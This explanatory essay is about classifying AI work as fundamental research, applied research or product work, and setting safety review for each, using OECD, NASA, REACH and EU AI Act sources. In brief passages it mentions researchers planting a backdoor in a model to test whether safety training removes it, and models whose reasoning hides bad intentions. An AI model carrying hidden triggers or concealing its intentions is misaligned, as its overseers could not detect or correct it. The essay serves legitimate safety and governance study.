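# Fundamental research, applied research and product work in AI development: how to tell them apart and what safety review each needs

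## What fundamental research, applied research and product work mean in AI

Organisations that develop AI do three broad kinds of work. Fundamental research, also called basic research, seeks general knowledge, such as how a learning algorithm behaves, without a particular use in mind. Applied research is original work towards a specific practical goal, and it often ends in a prototype. Product work, or productisation, turns a working prototype into something that customers or the public can rely on. This division is older than AI. It is relevant to safety review, which is a decision, based on stated evidence, about whether work may go ahead and under what conditions.

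One project can pass through all three stages. Suppose a few researchers want to know whether a model learns faster when it earns partial credit for half-finished answers. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it according to its scores, to train a tiny model to solve number puzzles on a single computer. This is fundamental research, since the puzzle-solver has no practical use and the output is a graph and perhaps a paper. A second team then does applied research by using the method to train a much larger model to fix bugs in real software. The team builds a prototype coding agent, a program in which the model reads files, edits them and runs commands with little human help. Product work comes later, when the company sells the agent as a service and engineers add accounts, billing, logs, a support desk and limits on what the agent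 may access or change.

### The OECD's definitions, and where a prototype falls

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* is the nearest thing to an official vocabulary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote it to help statisticians measure research and development (R&D). It divides R&D into three types. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but is directed "primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective". Experimental development is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience, and produces further knowledge, to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

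In the manual's computing examples, studying the properties of general algorithms for large amounts of real-time data is basic research. Studying how spammers operate, so as to reduce spam, is applied research. A start-up that takes researchers' code and develops the business case for a marketing product is doing experimental development. The puzzle-solver belongs with basic research, though a company rarely pays for such work out of pure curiosity. It usually funds what the OECD calls "oriented basic research", which is supported in the expectation that it will produce a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems.

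Productisation only partly overlaps with experimental development. It starts during R&D and continues well after R&D ends, with occasional returns when a fault in the finished product needs new research ("feedback R&D"). To count as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Much of the work of selling software does not meet these criteria. The OECD excludes adding user functions to an existing program, most customisation, and routine debugging once experimental development is over.

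Prototypes are close to that boundary. The OECD defines a prototype as an original model with all the technical and performance characteristics of the new product, and normally counts its design, construction and testing as R&D while the main objective is still to improve it. R&D ends once the builders have made the necessary changes and completed testing satisfactorily. Building extra copies to meet a temporary commercial need is not R&D, even if research staff do it. The OECD does not assign all prototypes to one of its three types of R&D, but its examples lean towards experimental development, such as the testing of a new radiation detector. People in AI use the word more loosely, and call a coding agent a prototype when it can do little more than repair bugs in one practice codebase. Work at that stage is often still applied research.

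The OECD made all these distinctions to measure R&D, so they don't reflect who might get hurt. An agent can still count as a prototype in R&D statistics while hundreds of employees use it every day.

### Readiness levels and the reviews between them

Engineers use a finer scale, called technology readiness levels. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists an exit condition for each level. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported basic principles, and the exit condition is a peer-reviewed publication. Leaving level 3 requires documented results that validate predictions about key parameters. At level 7, a prototype works in its real operating environment, and at level 9, the finished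 system has worked on an actual mission.

NASA has no firm rule for when a technology leaves fundamental research, but one of its senior technologists puts the move at level 3 or 4, when components are being actively developed and are ready to be tested inside a larger system. NASA also treats a major improvement to a finished technology as a new idea at level 1, while the original design stays at level 9. By the same reasoning, putting a new model into an old software product could return it to an early level, though the company might prefer to treat it as finished.

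*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scale to machine learning. It adds a level 0 and a formal review at the end of every level. The team presents its work against written requirements, and the reviewers either "graduate" the technology or return a list of remaining tasks. The reviewers change as the work matures.

| Level | Work | What the review covers |
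|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Ideas and mathematics, often without data | The research lead alone judges validity and possible novelty |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample data | Fellow researchers check scientific rigour |
| 2. Proof of principle | Trials in simulated settings | Whether results support the earlier claims and others could reproduce them |
| 3. System development | Cleaner, tested prototype code | Applied-AI staff and engineers join to check software practice |
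| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstration on real data | Practical value, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5. Capability | Handoff from R&D to product teams | Completion of the research tests; first product requirements |
| 6. Application development | Product-quality code for particular uses | Code, requirements, ethics and compulsory legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Connection to existing production systems | Data pipelines, test suites and ethics |
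| 8. Mission-ready | Trials of the final form under expected conditions | All stakeholder groups check every requirement; go or no-go |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | Owners repeat the review regularly and may send parts back |

The puzzle-solver would be at level 1 and the prototype coding agent at level 3 or 4. The paid service would have to pass through levels 5 to 8 before release. Lavin and colleagues want graduation from level 5 to be difficult because it commits a company's resources to a product. They report that teams commonly skip this stage, and that the industry's default is to take a pretrained model (one somebody else has already trained), adjust it on the company's own data and go straight to deployment, which skips levels 5 to 7.

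Three of the rules set by Lavin and colleagues matter for anyone checking a review. A system's level is that of its least mature part, so a polished interface does not raise the level of a system whose model is untested. Each requirement has a risk score, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's value on a scale from 1 to 10. Any change to a component of the deployed version returns the work to level 7 or earlier. Lavin and colleagues call these returns "switchbacks" and regard them as a normal part of development.

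The scheme is detailed, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of worked cases, largely from the team's own projects, in areas such as tissue images, particle physics, medical diagnosis and meteor detection. The team did not compare these with similar projects that didn't use the levels. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a medical review that graded studies on a version of this scale, treats the scores as a measure of how close a system is to routine use, not of scientific quality. The scores don't measure danger either, and an immature model can be hazardous.

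### The objection to a straight line

Numbered levels suggest that work moves in one direction, from science to products. This idea comes in large part from Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research and in 1945 wrote *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a plan for science in peacetime. Bush held that scientists do basic research without thinking about practical ends, and that this research sets the pace of technological improvement. The political scientist Donald Stokes objected to both claims in *Completing the Bush Model*.

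Stokes's main example was Louis Pasteur, who wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level and also wanted to stop milk spoiling and cattle dying of anthrax. Pasteur belongs at both ends of a single scale from basic to applied, so Stokes asked two separate questions of any research: does it seek fundamental understanding, and do considerations of use inspire it? The answer is yes only to the first question for Niels Bohr's work on the atom, only to the second for Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting, and to both for Pasteur's work. Stokes called this combination "use-inspired basic research", and it is the "Pasteur's quadrant" of his 1997 book.

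His second argument, which fits AI even better, was that scientists often study things that exist only because engineers made them. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out the physics of surfaces he had encountered in General Electric's electronic components, and the same work gave the company valuable patents. A researcher who asks why a commercial language model invents facts is likewise studying a phenomenon that did not exist until somebody built the technology.

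Most of the three-stage scheme still holds if the stages need not follow a fixed order. The OECD denies that basic research must lead to applied research and then to development, and Lavin and colleagues include "switchbacks" in their process, which return work to an earlier stage. *RIP*, an essay in the American policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology, makes a harder criticism. It objects that Stokes kept the words "basic" and "applied", which depend on what the researcher had in mind at the time, and it proposes following discoveries and inventions over decades instead. The essay is about research policy, but its point about motives also applies to safety, because a reviewer can learn very little about what a model can do from why a researcher trained it.

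### How developers make a large language model

A large language model generates text piece by piece, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Most current models have billions of them. Developers first compare data, designs and training methods in experiments on small models, then use the results to predict how a model of the size they can afford will perform.

The next stage is pre-training, in which software trains the model on enormous quantities of text and computer code, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually comes next. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint can differ considerably in ability from a late one.

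Pre-training produces a model that continues text but is not yet a helpful assistant. In later training, often called post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, using scores that may come from human judges, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers of a commercial model would use the partial-credit method from the puzzle experiment at this stage.

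Evaluation means testing checkpoints for useful abilities, dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. In a simplified account, internal deployment comes next, making the model available only inside the organisation that built it. External deployment makes it available outside the organisation, whether to a few partners or to everyone. Definitions vary slightly. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes one definition of internal models that allows access for a few outside experts.

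These distinctions are less clear in practice. Pistillo collects examples from the developers' own reports. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage training, so employees were working with versions of the model before there was a finished one to evaluate. Some models may also never be released outside the company, and a review that waits for release will miss them.

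### A model and the system around it

A model is a file of parameters and the code to run it. A system is what people use, and it includes the model, its standing instructions, the tools it can call, its permissions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the monitoring and the interface. The prototype coding agent and a plain chat window can contain the same model. The chat window only displays a bad command, but the agent can execute it, and may delete a company's data if it has the password to the database.

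Testing a model is therefore not enough to show that a system built on it is safe. Nor do tests of the system establish the model's safety, since a filter may hide an ability that the model still has and that reappears when somebody builds a different product on it. Lavin and colleagues make a related distinction at level 5, where an isolated algorithm becomes a module of a larger application and needs to be tested as such.

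### One model in three roles

General-purpose models are hard to classify under this scheme because a single model can be at every stage in the same week. For example, one team studies how the model inside the coding agent represents a bug, which makes the model a research object. Another team uses it to write code for training the next model, which makes it a research tool. It is also a product, because customers pay for it. Pistillo cites Anthropic's statement that it uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones, and singles this out as a potentially concerning use because the successors may well be more capable.

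It therefore makes more sense to ask what stage each use of the model is in than to ask about the model itself, since the study, the training work and the paid service each have their own purpose, set of people exposed and degree of maturity. Lavin and colleagues' levels fit such uses fairly well, but they fit a large pre-training run badly. The developer has no single application in view during pre-training, so the run resembles early research. At levels 0 and 1, the reviewers come only from the research team and look at mathematics and scientific rigour. That is plenty for a puzzle-solver on one computer, but a run on thousands of chips may produce abilities that nobody set out to create, and security does not become an explicit subject of review until level 4.

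The boundaries matter for safety testing because the potential for harm grows at each one. The puzzle-solver can harm almost nobody, the prototype agent can delete a colleague's files or leak a password, and the service can do the same to thousands of strangers. A review at one stage has little reason to include the tests that the next stage needs, because the researchers had no passwords to protect and the prototype's users were staff who knew its quirks. A company that tests only before the sale lets its staff use the system untested for months, and one that keeps calling a widely used tool "research" can keep postponing the tests.

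## How to decide which stage a project is in

Reviewers need a way to classify work that does not depend on what the team calls it. In most cases, they can ask four questions about each use of a model: what the work is for, how large it is, how well the team has contained it, and who or what its outputs can reach. Each answer points to a light, intermediate or full review. These levels correspond roughly to fundamental research, applied research and product work.

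| Question | Light review | Intermediate review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the work for? | General knowledge, with no particular use in view | A specific practical goal, such as a cheaper training method or a prototype | Something that customers or the public will rely on |
| How large is it? | Models no more able than ones the organisation has already tested | Trials that go somewhat beyond tested models | Runs as large as those behind the organisation's main products, or larger |
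| How well has the team contained it? | Isolated machines, with no real passwords or personal data | Limited, monitored contact with outside people or systems | Power to act on live systems, or no dependable limits |
| Who or what can its outputs reach? | The research team, and readers of its papers | Other staff, named partners or the training of later models | Customers, the public or systems they depend on |

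The most exposed answer, the one furthest to the right in the table, decides the level of review. If three answers point to a light review and one to a full review, the project gets a full review. The team should record each answer with its evidence and the date, so that somebody else can check it later. No law prescribes this procedure, and each organisation has to set its own boundaries between the columns, preferably before it has a project near one of them.

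### The comparison with chemicals law

The four questions draw heavily on REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals. Pistillo turned to REACH because the EU's AI Act treats scientific research more leniently than product-oriented research but defines neither. REACH makes a similar distinction and defines both terms. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers REACH, explains them in its *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017).

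Scientific research and development means experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than 1 tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific development in which a company uses a pilot plant or production trials to work out a manufacturing process or test possible uses of a substance. It includes trials in full-scale production, whatever the tonnage.

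"Controlled conditions" means that the laboratory takes measures to limit how much people and the environment are exposed to the substance. For example, it may collect the waste and let only qualified people handle the substance. The laboratory has to minimise exposure if the hazards are not yet known, and control it if they are. A newly trained model resembles a substance with unknown hazards, because nobody has measured its abilities.

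The law regulates scientific research much less strictly than product-oriented research. A substance used for scientific research is exempt from authorisation and restriction rules that might otherwise apply. A company doing product-oriented research with a tonne or more of a substance is exempt from registering it for five years, but only if it notifies the agency. The company may share the substance only with customers it has listed, must keep it from the general public, and must collect whatever is left when the exemption ends.

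Pistillo draws two tests from these rules, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI. Pistillo's scientific examples include "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault in a controlled setting. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) in a model and checked whether safety training removed it. Pistillo also counts mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a model's computations, as scientific. In one such study, OpenAI used models similar to the now outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their parameters to zero to make the computations easier to separate. The product-oriented examples are new reinforcement-learning methods that patch weaknesses in current systems, and ways to use training chips more efficiently.

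Pistillo treats controlled conditions as part of scale, but they deserve a separate question because a project's size doesn't determine how well it is contained. They may be the reason for the lighter rules, since an accident in a properly controlled experiment would plausibly do less damage, as Pistillo notes in a footnote. The customer list and the ban on supplying the public correspond to the question about outputs.

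### Why purpose or scale alone is not enough

Purpose is the most obvious test of a project's stage and the easiest to get wrong. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research*, Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) examine an exemption for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. They object that goals change over time and that the original intention can be difficult to prove. In one of their hypothetical cases, developers start building a system to detect melanoma in hospital patients, then decide halfway through to finish it and use it purely for research. They cannot say whether the exemption covers this system.

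Motives are also often mixed. Some funders require universities to have a commercial partner, even for research with no clear application at the start, and many investigators cannot tell whether their work will have an application. Pistillo raises a similar doubt about general knowledge, since a developer may base its next models on a newly discovered learning method. Meszaros and colleagues offer legal analysis and invented scenarios, so they do not show how often companies abuse a research label, but their argument does not depend on such abuse. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on the exemptions.

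EU privacy law has the same difficulty because it relaxes some rules for scientific research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, tries to solve it by looking for signs that an outsider can check. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a version for public consultation, list six:

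- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to the field's ethical standards
- verifiable results, open to criticism and shared with others
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute to science or apply existing knowledge in new ways

If the work meets all six, regulators can presume it is scientific research. If it doesn't, the organisation has to justify calling it that. A commercial aim does not disqualify the work. In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up studies bias in generative models with a university, passes an ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This is research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify.

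A safety reviewer can use the six signs to check what a team says about its purpose, and should put the burden of proof where the EDPB puts it. The signs don't help set the level of review, because the EDPB wrote them to decide who gets the privacy exceptions, and a team could meet all six while training a model with dangerous abilities.

Scale is easier to measure, but it can mislead in both directions. Pistillo cites the Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator at CERN) and the Human Brain Project as enormous projects that were not aimed at a product, and points out that EU privacy law does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. But a small program that holds the password to a customer database can do a lot of harm with very little computing. AI also has no obvious unit of scale equivalent to the tonne. The amount of computing used in training comes closest, but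 it leaves out how many people use the model and what the model has permission to do.

### Sorting five projects

The table below gives the answers for five invented projects. A similar project with different permissions or users could have different answers.

| Project | Purpose | Scale | Containment | Outputs | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study on a small model | Light | Light | Light | Light | Light |
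| More efficient training algorithm | Intermediate | Light | Light | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Large reinforcement-learning run | Light | Full | Intermediate | Light | Full |
| Coding agent used by staff | Intermediate | Light | Full | Intermediate | Full |
| Free public demonstration | Light | Light | Intermediate | Full | Full |

In the interpretability study, researchers take a small model apart to see how it stores facts. They want general knowledge, and the model is far weaker than anything the company sells. It runs on isolated machines without tools, and the only output is a paper. All four answers therefore point to fundamental research. The answer on outputs would change if the team also put the model's parameters online for anyone to download. Chemicals law is stricter about sharing. According to ECHA, a university that sends even a tiny research sample to another institute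 has placed the substance on the market under the EU's labelling rules and has to classify it.

A team is looking for a way to train models with less computing power. Its experiments are small and isolated, which favors a light review. But its aim is practical, the work is close to Pistillo's product-oriented example of using chips better, and the resulting method could affect every model the company trains afterwards. The project therefore gets an intermediate review, which should settle what has to happen before anyone uses the method in a main training run.

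In the **reinforcement-learning run**, a team trains a model on thousands of chips for several weeks to find out how its skill at long software tasks grows with practice. The stated purpose is general knowledge, and only the team can use the checkpoints. Containment is intermediate because the model practises on simulated computers that can download software through a filter. The deciding factor is scale. Nobody knows what a model trained this far can do, so the run needs a full review, which should concentrate on the model's abilities and the security of the checkpoints. There are no customers to consider yet.

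**The staff coding agent.** The team built this agent on a model that the company has already tested and sells, so judged by scale alone it needs only a light review. Its purpose is applied research, because the team is still finding out whether the prototype saves time. Its outputs are an intermediate case, because colleagues use it but a person approves each change before it reaches customers. However, the agent runs commands with the permissions of whoever started it, and some of those people can delete the company's database. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal models and their users often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code. The agent therefore needs a full review on containment grounds, even though the company has not released the agent.

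**The public demonstration.** A research group puts a small chatbot on a website to collect examples of confusing answers and learn about language models in general. The chatbot uses one server and cannot act on other systems, but strangers can type anything into it and the server keeps their messages, so containment is intermediate. Anyone can read its answers and act on them, so the project needs a full review, even though the chatbot is free. Meszaros and colleagues explain that even under the AI Act, a provider can place a system on the market without charging for it.

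### Why the most exposed answer decides

The answers disagree in four of these five projects, so the procedure needs a rule for combining them. Averaging would work poorly because the four questions cover separate ways of causing harm, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another. If a light answer scores 1 point, an intermediate one 2 and a full one 3, the public demonstration would average 1.75 and be rated intermediate at most, because its small server would offset the risk of letting strangers use it. The reinforcement-learning run would get the same score, although its risk has a completely different source.

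REACH combines its tests in a similar way. An experiment with 2 tonnes of a substance is not scientific research under the regulation, even in a controlled laboratory, and neither is an uncontrolled experiment with a few grams. Lavin and colleagues' rule that a system is only as mature as its least mature part follows the same logic. Combining the tests this way also makes the procedure harder to manipulate. A team can easily rewrite its statement of purpose, but this will not lower the level of review if the agent still has the database password.

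The procedure is deliberately stricter than chemicals law on one point. Pistillo notes that REACH does not appear to rank scale and purpose, but ECHA counts even product-oriented work as scientific research if it stays below 1 tonne a year, so a small quantity outweighs a commercial purpose in that case. The training algorithm would get a light review by that standard. The procedure is stricter because, unlike a small quantity of solvent, a method that worked on a toy model can be scaled up with almost no effort when engineers copy it into the company's largest run.

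The main objection is that the rule will produce too many full reviews. Meszaros and colleagues warn that regulators who enforce the limits of the research exemption too rigidly could treat legitimate research as commercial, slow it down or push it into countries with weaker rules. Internal reviews could have a similar effect. A very large but harmless physics model would get a full review for its size alone. This is a real drawback, but there are two ways to reduce it. The reviewer can concentrate on whatever caused the high answer, which for the physics model would mean testing its abilities and skipping questions about customer support. The team can also change whatever caused the high answer, for example by removing the coding agent's access to the database.

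The objection that strong containment should compensate for large scale is harder to answer, because it is sometimes right. But whether the containment is strong enough depends on what the model can do, and the reviewer doesn't know that before testing it. The team can use the full review to show that its containment is adequate.

### Signs of a wrong classification

A common sign that a project has moved past research is that people rely on the tool in their daily work and complain when it stops, while the team still calls it an experiment. The same problem can arise when a company releases a model to the public under an experimental label, as in the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chemicals law limits how long a research label can apply. According to ECHA, a company that wants more than five years for product-oriented research must submit a research programme that justifies the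 extension, and should be able to say what it achieved in the first period. A reviewer of an AI project can ask for the same things. If a team cannot name an open research question or the result that would end the experiment, it is probably running a service.

A project may also be split into pieces that are each too small to trigger a review. Meszaros and colleagues describe a hypothetical diagnostic platform that its developers split into three systems. The developers submit the image-preparation model for approved testing in a hospital and keep the two diagnostic models in the laboratory, where those models can still benefit indirectly from the hospital conditions. In an AI company, the pieces might be a training run divided among several budgets, or an agent whose model, tools and permissions belong to separate teams. ECHA prevents this kind of splitting with chemicals by applying its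 one-tonne threshold to the whole legal entity that makes or imports the substance, not to each site, laboratory or analysis. Similarly, the reviewer should add up all the training that went into a model and apply the four questions to the assembled system.

In other cases somebody reuses a research artefact in a product without a new decision. A hospital's research unit might build a lung cancer tool to study scans, and doctors might then start using it on patients. At an AI company the artefact is more likely to be a checkpoint, a dataset or training code that an engineer finds in a shared folder. The original classification may have been correct, but it applied only to the original use. Chemicals law treats different uses of the same substance separately. In an example from ECHA, a company that makes 11 tonnes a year and uses 2 of them for product-oriented research notifies the agency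 of those 2 tonnes and registers the other 9 in the normal way. A reviewer can check for unapproved reuse by tracing each component of a product back to its source and asking who approved it for this purpose.

A system can also be uncontained even if nobody sees its answers. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a device that sits silently in a hospital room and streams conversations between doctors and patients to the developer's laboratory, which tests its predictions on them. The doctor never sees the predictions, but the device is still outside the laboratory and collecting private information. Asking about containment should reveal this, even though asking about outputs does not.

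### When to classify again

A classification lasts only as long as the answers behind it. The team should repeat the four questions before it makes any change that could alter one of them, and straight away if it discovers that such a change has already happened. Delaney and colleagues offer a useful list of triggers, although they wrote it to decide when a developer owes regulators a new risk report. Combined with the chemical rules, it gives the following occasions for a new classification:

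- **A new purpose.** Somebody wants to use the model, data or method for something the original decision did not cover.
- **Greater ability.** The team moves to a next-generation model, or trains an existing one further so that it becomes substantially better at acting on its own.
- **Weaker safeguards.** The team removes filters or oversight, for example by using a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safety restrictions.
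- **An unfamiliar kind of training.** The new method makes bad intentions harder to rule out, as when a model reasons in strings of numbers and not in a human language.
- **New users or permissions.** The system becomes available to another group, or gains access to more data, money or machines.
- **An incident.** Something significant happens that the earlier review did not foresee.

Delaney and colleagues do not think a small change, such as one extra tool, a bug fix or revised standing instructions, requires a new report by itself. This is reasonable for most software, but the number of tools added is a poor guide for agents. The coding agent's classification would stay the same if it gained ten tools for formatting text. But a single tool that let it publish code to customers without a person's approval would change the answer on outputs from intermediate to full, and the reviewer would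 have to consider customers as well as staff.

Internal models change quickly through short-lived variants, and Delaney and colleagues warn that a series of minor additions can produce a system notably riskier than the one the company assessed. They recommend a report every three months to catch this, and an updated report within 14 days when a change undermines the earlier safety argument. The three-month interval would also suit routine reclassification, but a 14-day delay in reclassifying would be too long because the users are exposed from the first day.

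## What the law requires at each stage

AI laws mostly impose duties when certain events happen, such as the first sale of a system, and not at particular stages of research. A project that needs a full safety review may therefore be subject to few legal duties, so a reviewer has to check the law separately.

The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024. It bans some practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and border control, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include the large language models behind most current products. The Act generally applies once a system is "placed on the market" (first supplied to others in the EU, whether or not they pay) or "put into service" (first used for its intended purpose). Most duties fall on the provider,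 which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it.

The Act has two exemptions for research. Meszaros and colleagues call them the development-phase exemption (Article 2(8)), which covers unfinished systems whatever their purpose, and the scientific-use exemption (Article 2(6)), which covers finished systems whose only purpose is science.

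### Development before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A commercial aim makes no difference, because Recital 25 includes "product-oriented" research in the exemption. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and they guide how the binding articles are interpreted but are not binding themselves. The puzzle-solver, the training run and the first versions of the coding agent can all qualify, even if the company has planned from the start to sell the agent.

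The exemption ends when the resulting system goes on sale or into service. Other EU law still applies before then, so a team that trains a model on personal data has to follow privacy law from the first day. Pistillo points out that it is unclear which activities the article covers. It could cover everything from the first small experiments to pre-training and post-training, or only some of this work.

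However, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must consider the Act during development. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that such models could cause. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models applies this duty throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. Companies that sign the Code agree to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. These duties apply only to models that the Act covers, which may exclude a model that never leaves the laboratory. But a company that plans to release a model in the EU will need evidence from the training period that it may be unable to collect afterwards.

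### Testing outside the laboratory

The development-phase exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a hospital that tries a system for six months, with the patients' consent and the authorities' approval. The developer uses the trial to collect data and check that the system meets the legal requirements before it goes on the market. Without such approval, a doctor may not rely on the predictions of a system still under development.

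The Act does not define "real-world conditions", so the boundary between development and real-world testing is uncertain. The silent hospital device described earlier, which streams conversations to a laboratory and shows the doctor nothing, is a difficult case. According to Meszaros and colleagues, its classification depends on what the system is for. If the developer intends it to help with diagnosis, running it in the hospital may count as real-world testing, even though nobody there sees its predictions. The developer would then need prior approval, informed consent, oversight and a time limit. If the device is there only to check the hardware, the data connection or the effect of background noise, the work may still count as development.

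Meszaros and colleagues also describe two ways a company might try to exploit the boundary. It could collect data in Belgium and hire a company in India to test the model on patients there, or it could claim to be using a simulation while feeding in small amounts of live data. They think such schemes are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the provider is. This argument is less convincing for the Indian trial, because those patients live outside the EU. The answer may be clearer for their example of the diagnostic platform split into three systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several systems as one if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

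The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the digital omnibus, allow more real-world testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the approval procedure used to cover only the high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, such as employment and law enforcement. The procedure now also covers high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. For another group of products, including machinery, each member state may set up its own testing framework.

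A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so this approval procedure would rarely apply to it. The company still has to decide when a trial stops being development. As in the hospital example, it can ask whether the agent is already doing the job it was built for. Measuring how well the agent repairs planted bugs in a practice codebase is development. Letting fifty engineers use it on the company's own software is closer to real-world testing, and may already count as putting it into service.

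### Systems made only for science

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. The exemption can cover a system already in use, but only if both its development and its use are solely for that purpose. Development and use can each meet or fail this condition, which gives the four combinations that Meszaros and colleagues examine.

| Developed solely for research? | Used solely for research? | Exempt? |
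|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Unclear |
| No | No | No |

A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory is exempt. A hospital research unit loses the exemption if doctors start using its lung cancer tool in routine care. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a system that was built for another purpose but is now used only for research. Read literally, Article 2(6) does not exempt such a system, but Meszaros and colleagues find this result illogical. They give the example of a system that developers built to screen patients but then decided to use only for studying medical images.

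Under Recital 25, any system that people may use in research remains under the Act unless it is made and used solely for science. A university that buys a commercial diagnostic tool is therefore not exempt, even if it never uses the tool on a patient. The melanoma system from the previous section, which became a research project halfway through, is harder to classify because it is unclear whether science has to be the only purpose throughout development or only at the end. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model that turns out to be commercially valuable loses its exemption retroactively, or whether nobody may ever use it outside research. A team that hopes to rely on Article 2(6) should therefore record its system's purpose at the start and the date of any change.

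Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, as covering only models and systems custom-made for science and, by analogy with chemicals law, excluding product-oriented research. On this reading, a tool for making the company's training runs cheaper would come under the Act once staff in the EU started using it, although the development-phase exemption would have covered building it. Pistillo even considers it possible that "scientific research and development" does not refer to research on AI at all, only to scientific projects more broadly.

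AI laboratories have a further difficulty because they often do research on their commercial models. Suppose interpretability researchers build a system for scientific research around a model that the company sells and did not make for that purpose. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the "or" could exempt the system on its own, though another part of the same legal commentary disagrees. Recital 109 is broader. It refers to people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, which suggests that research use is enough. But a recital cannot override an article, so a company would be unwise to depend on the recital's wording.

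The legal scholar Michèle Finck also addressed the limits of the exemption in a 2025 article, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. Pistillo cites the article for the point that using a system for research is not enough to exempt it, and for its comparison with EU privacy law. Scientific research has a broad meaning in privacy law that includes applied research, technological development and privately funded work, while the AI Act's exemption requires research to be the sole purpose. A company can therefore count as doing research under privacy law and still fall outside Article 2(6).

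The drug industry interprets the exemptions more broadly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations argues that AI systems "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D" are exempt. This wording covers only how a system is used, but Article 2(6) also requires that the system was developed specifically for research. A drug company that uses a general-purpose commercial model to look for new molecules would meet the requirement on use but not the one on development.

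### Whether use inside the company counts

The AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, and Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies. The best argument that it does is the Act's definition of "putting into service", which covers supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. A developer that gives its coding agent to engineers in an EU office has therefore arguably put the agent into service, even if the company is American.

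Pistillo identifies two more ways the Act could apply. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could include the EU staff of a foreign developer. The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output, so the agent could run entirely in California and still be covered if colleagues in the EU used the research it produced. A weaker argument is that internal use counts as placing a system on the market. The definition refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which could include a company's own business. But Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the phrase beyond its natural meaning and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

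The Act applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market, and does not mention putting them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 narrows this exclusion to models used solely for such work. Together, these provisions suggest that a purely internal model is outside the Act.

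Pistillo replies by citing another part of Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Employees mostly use a model through an agent or another such system, so in most cases the Act would cover both. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models and exempt those built on the most capable models.

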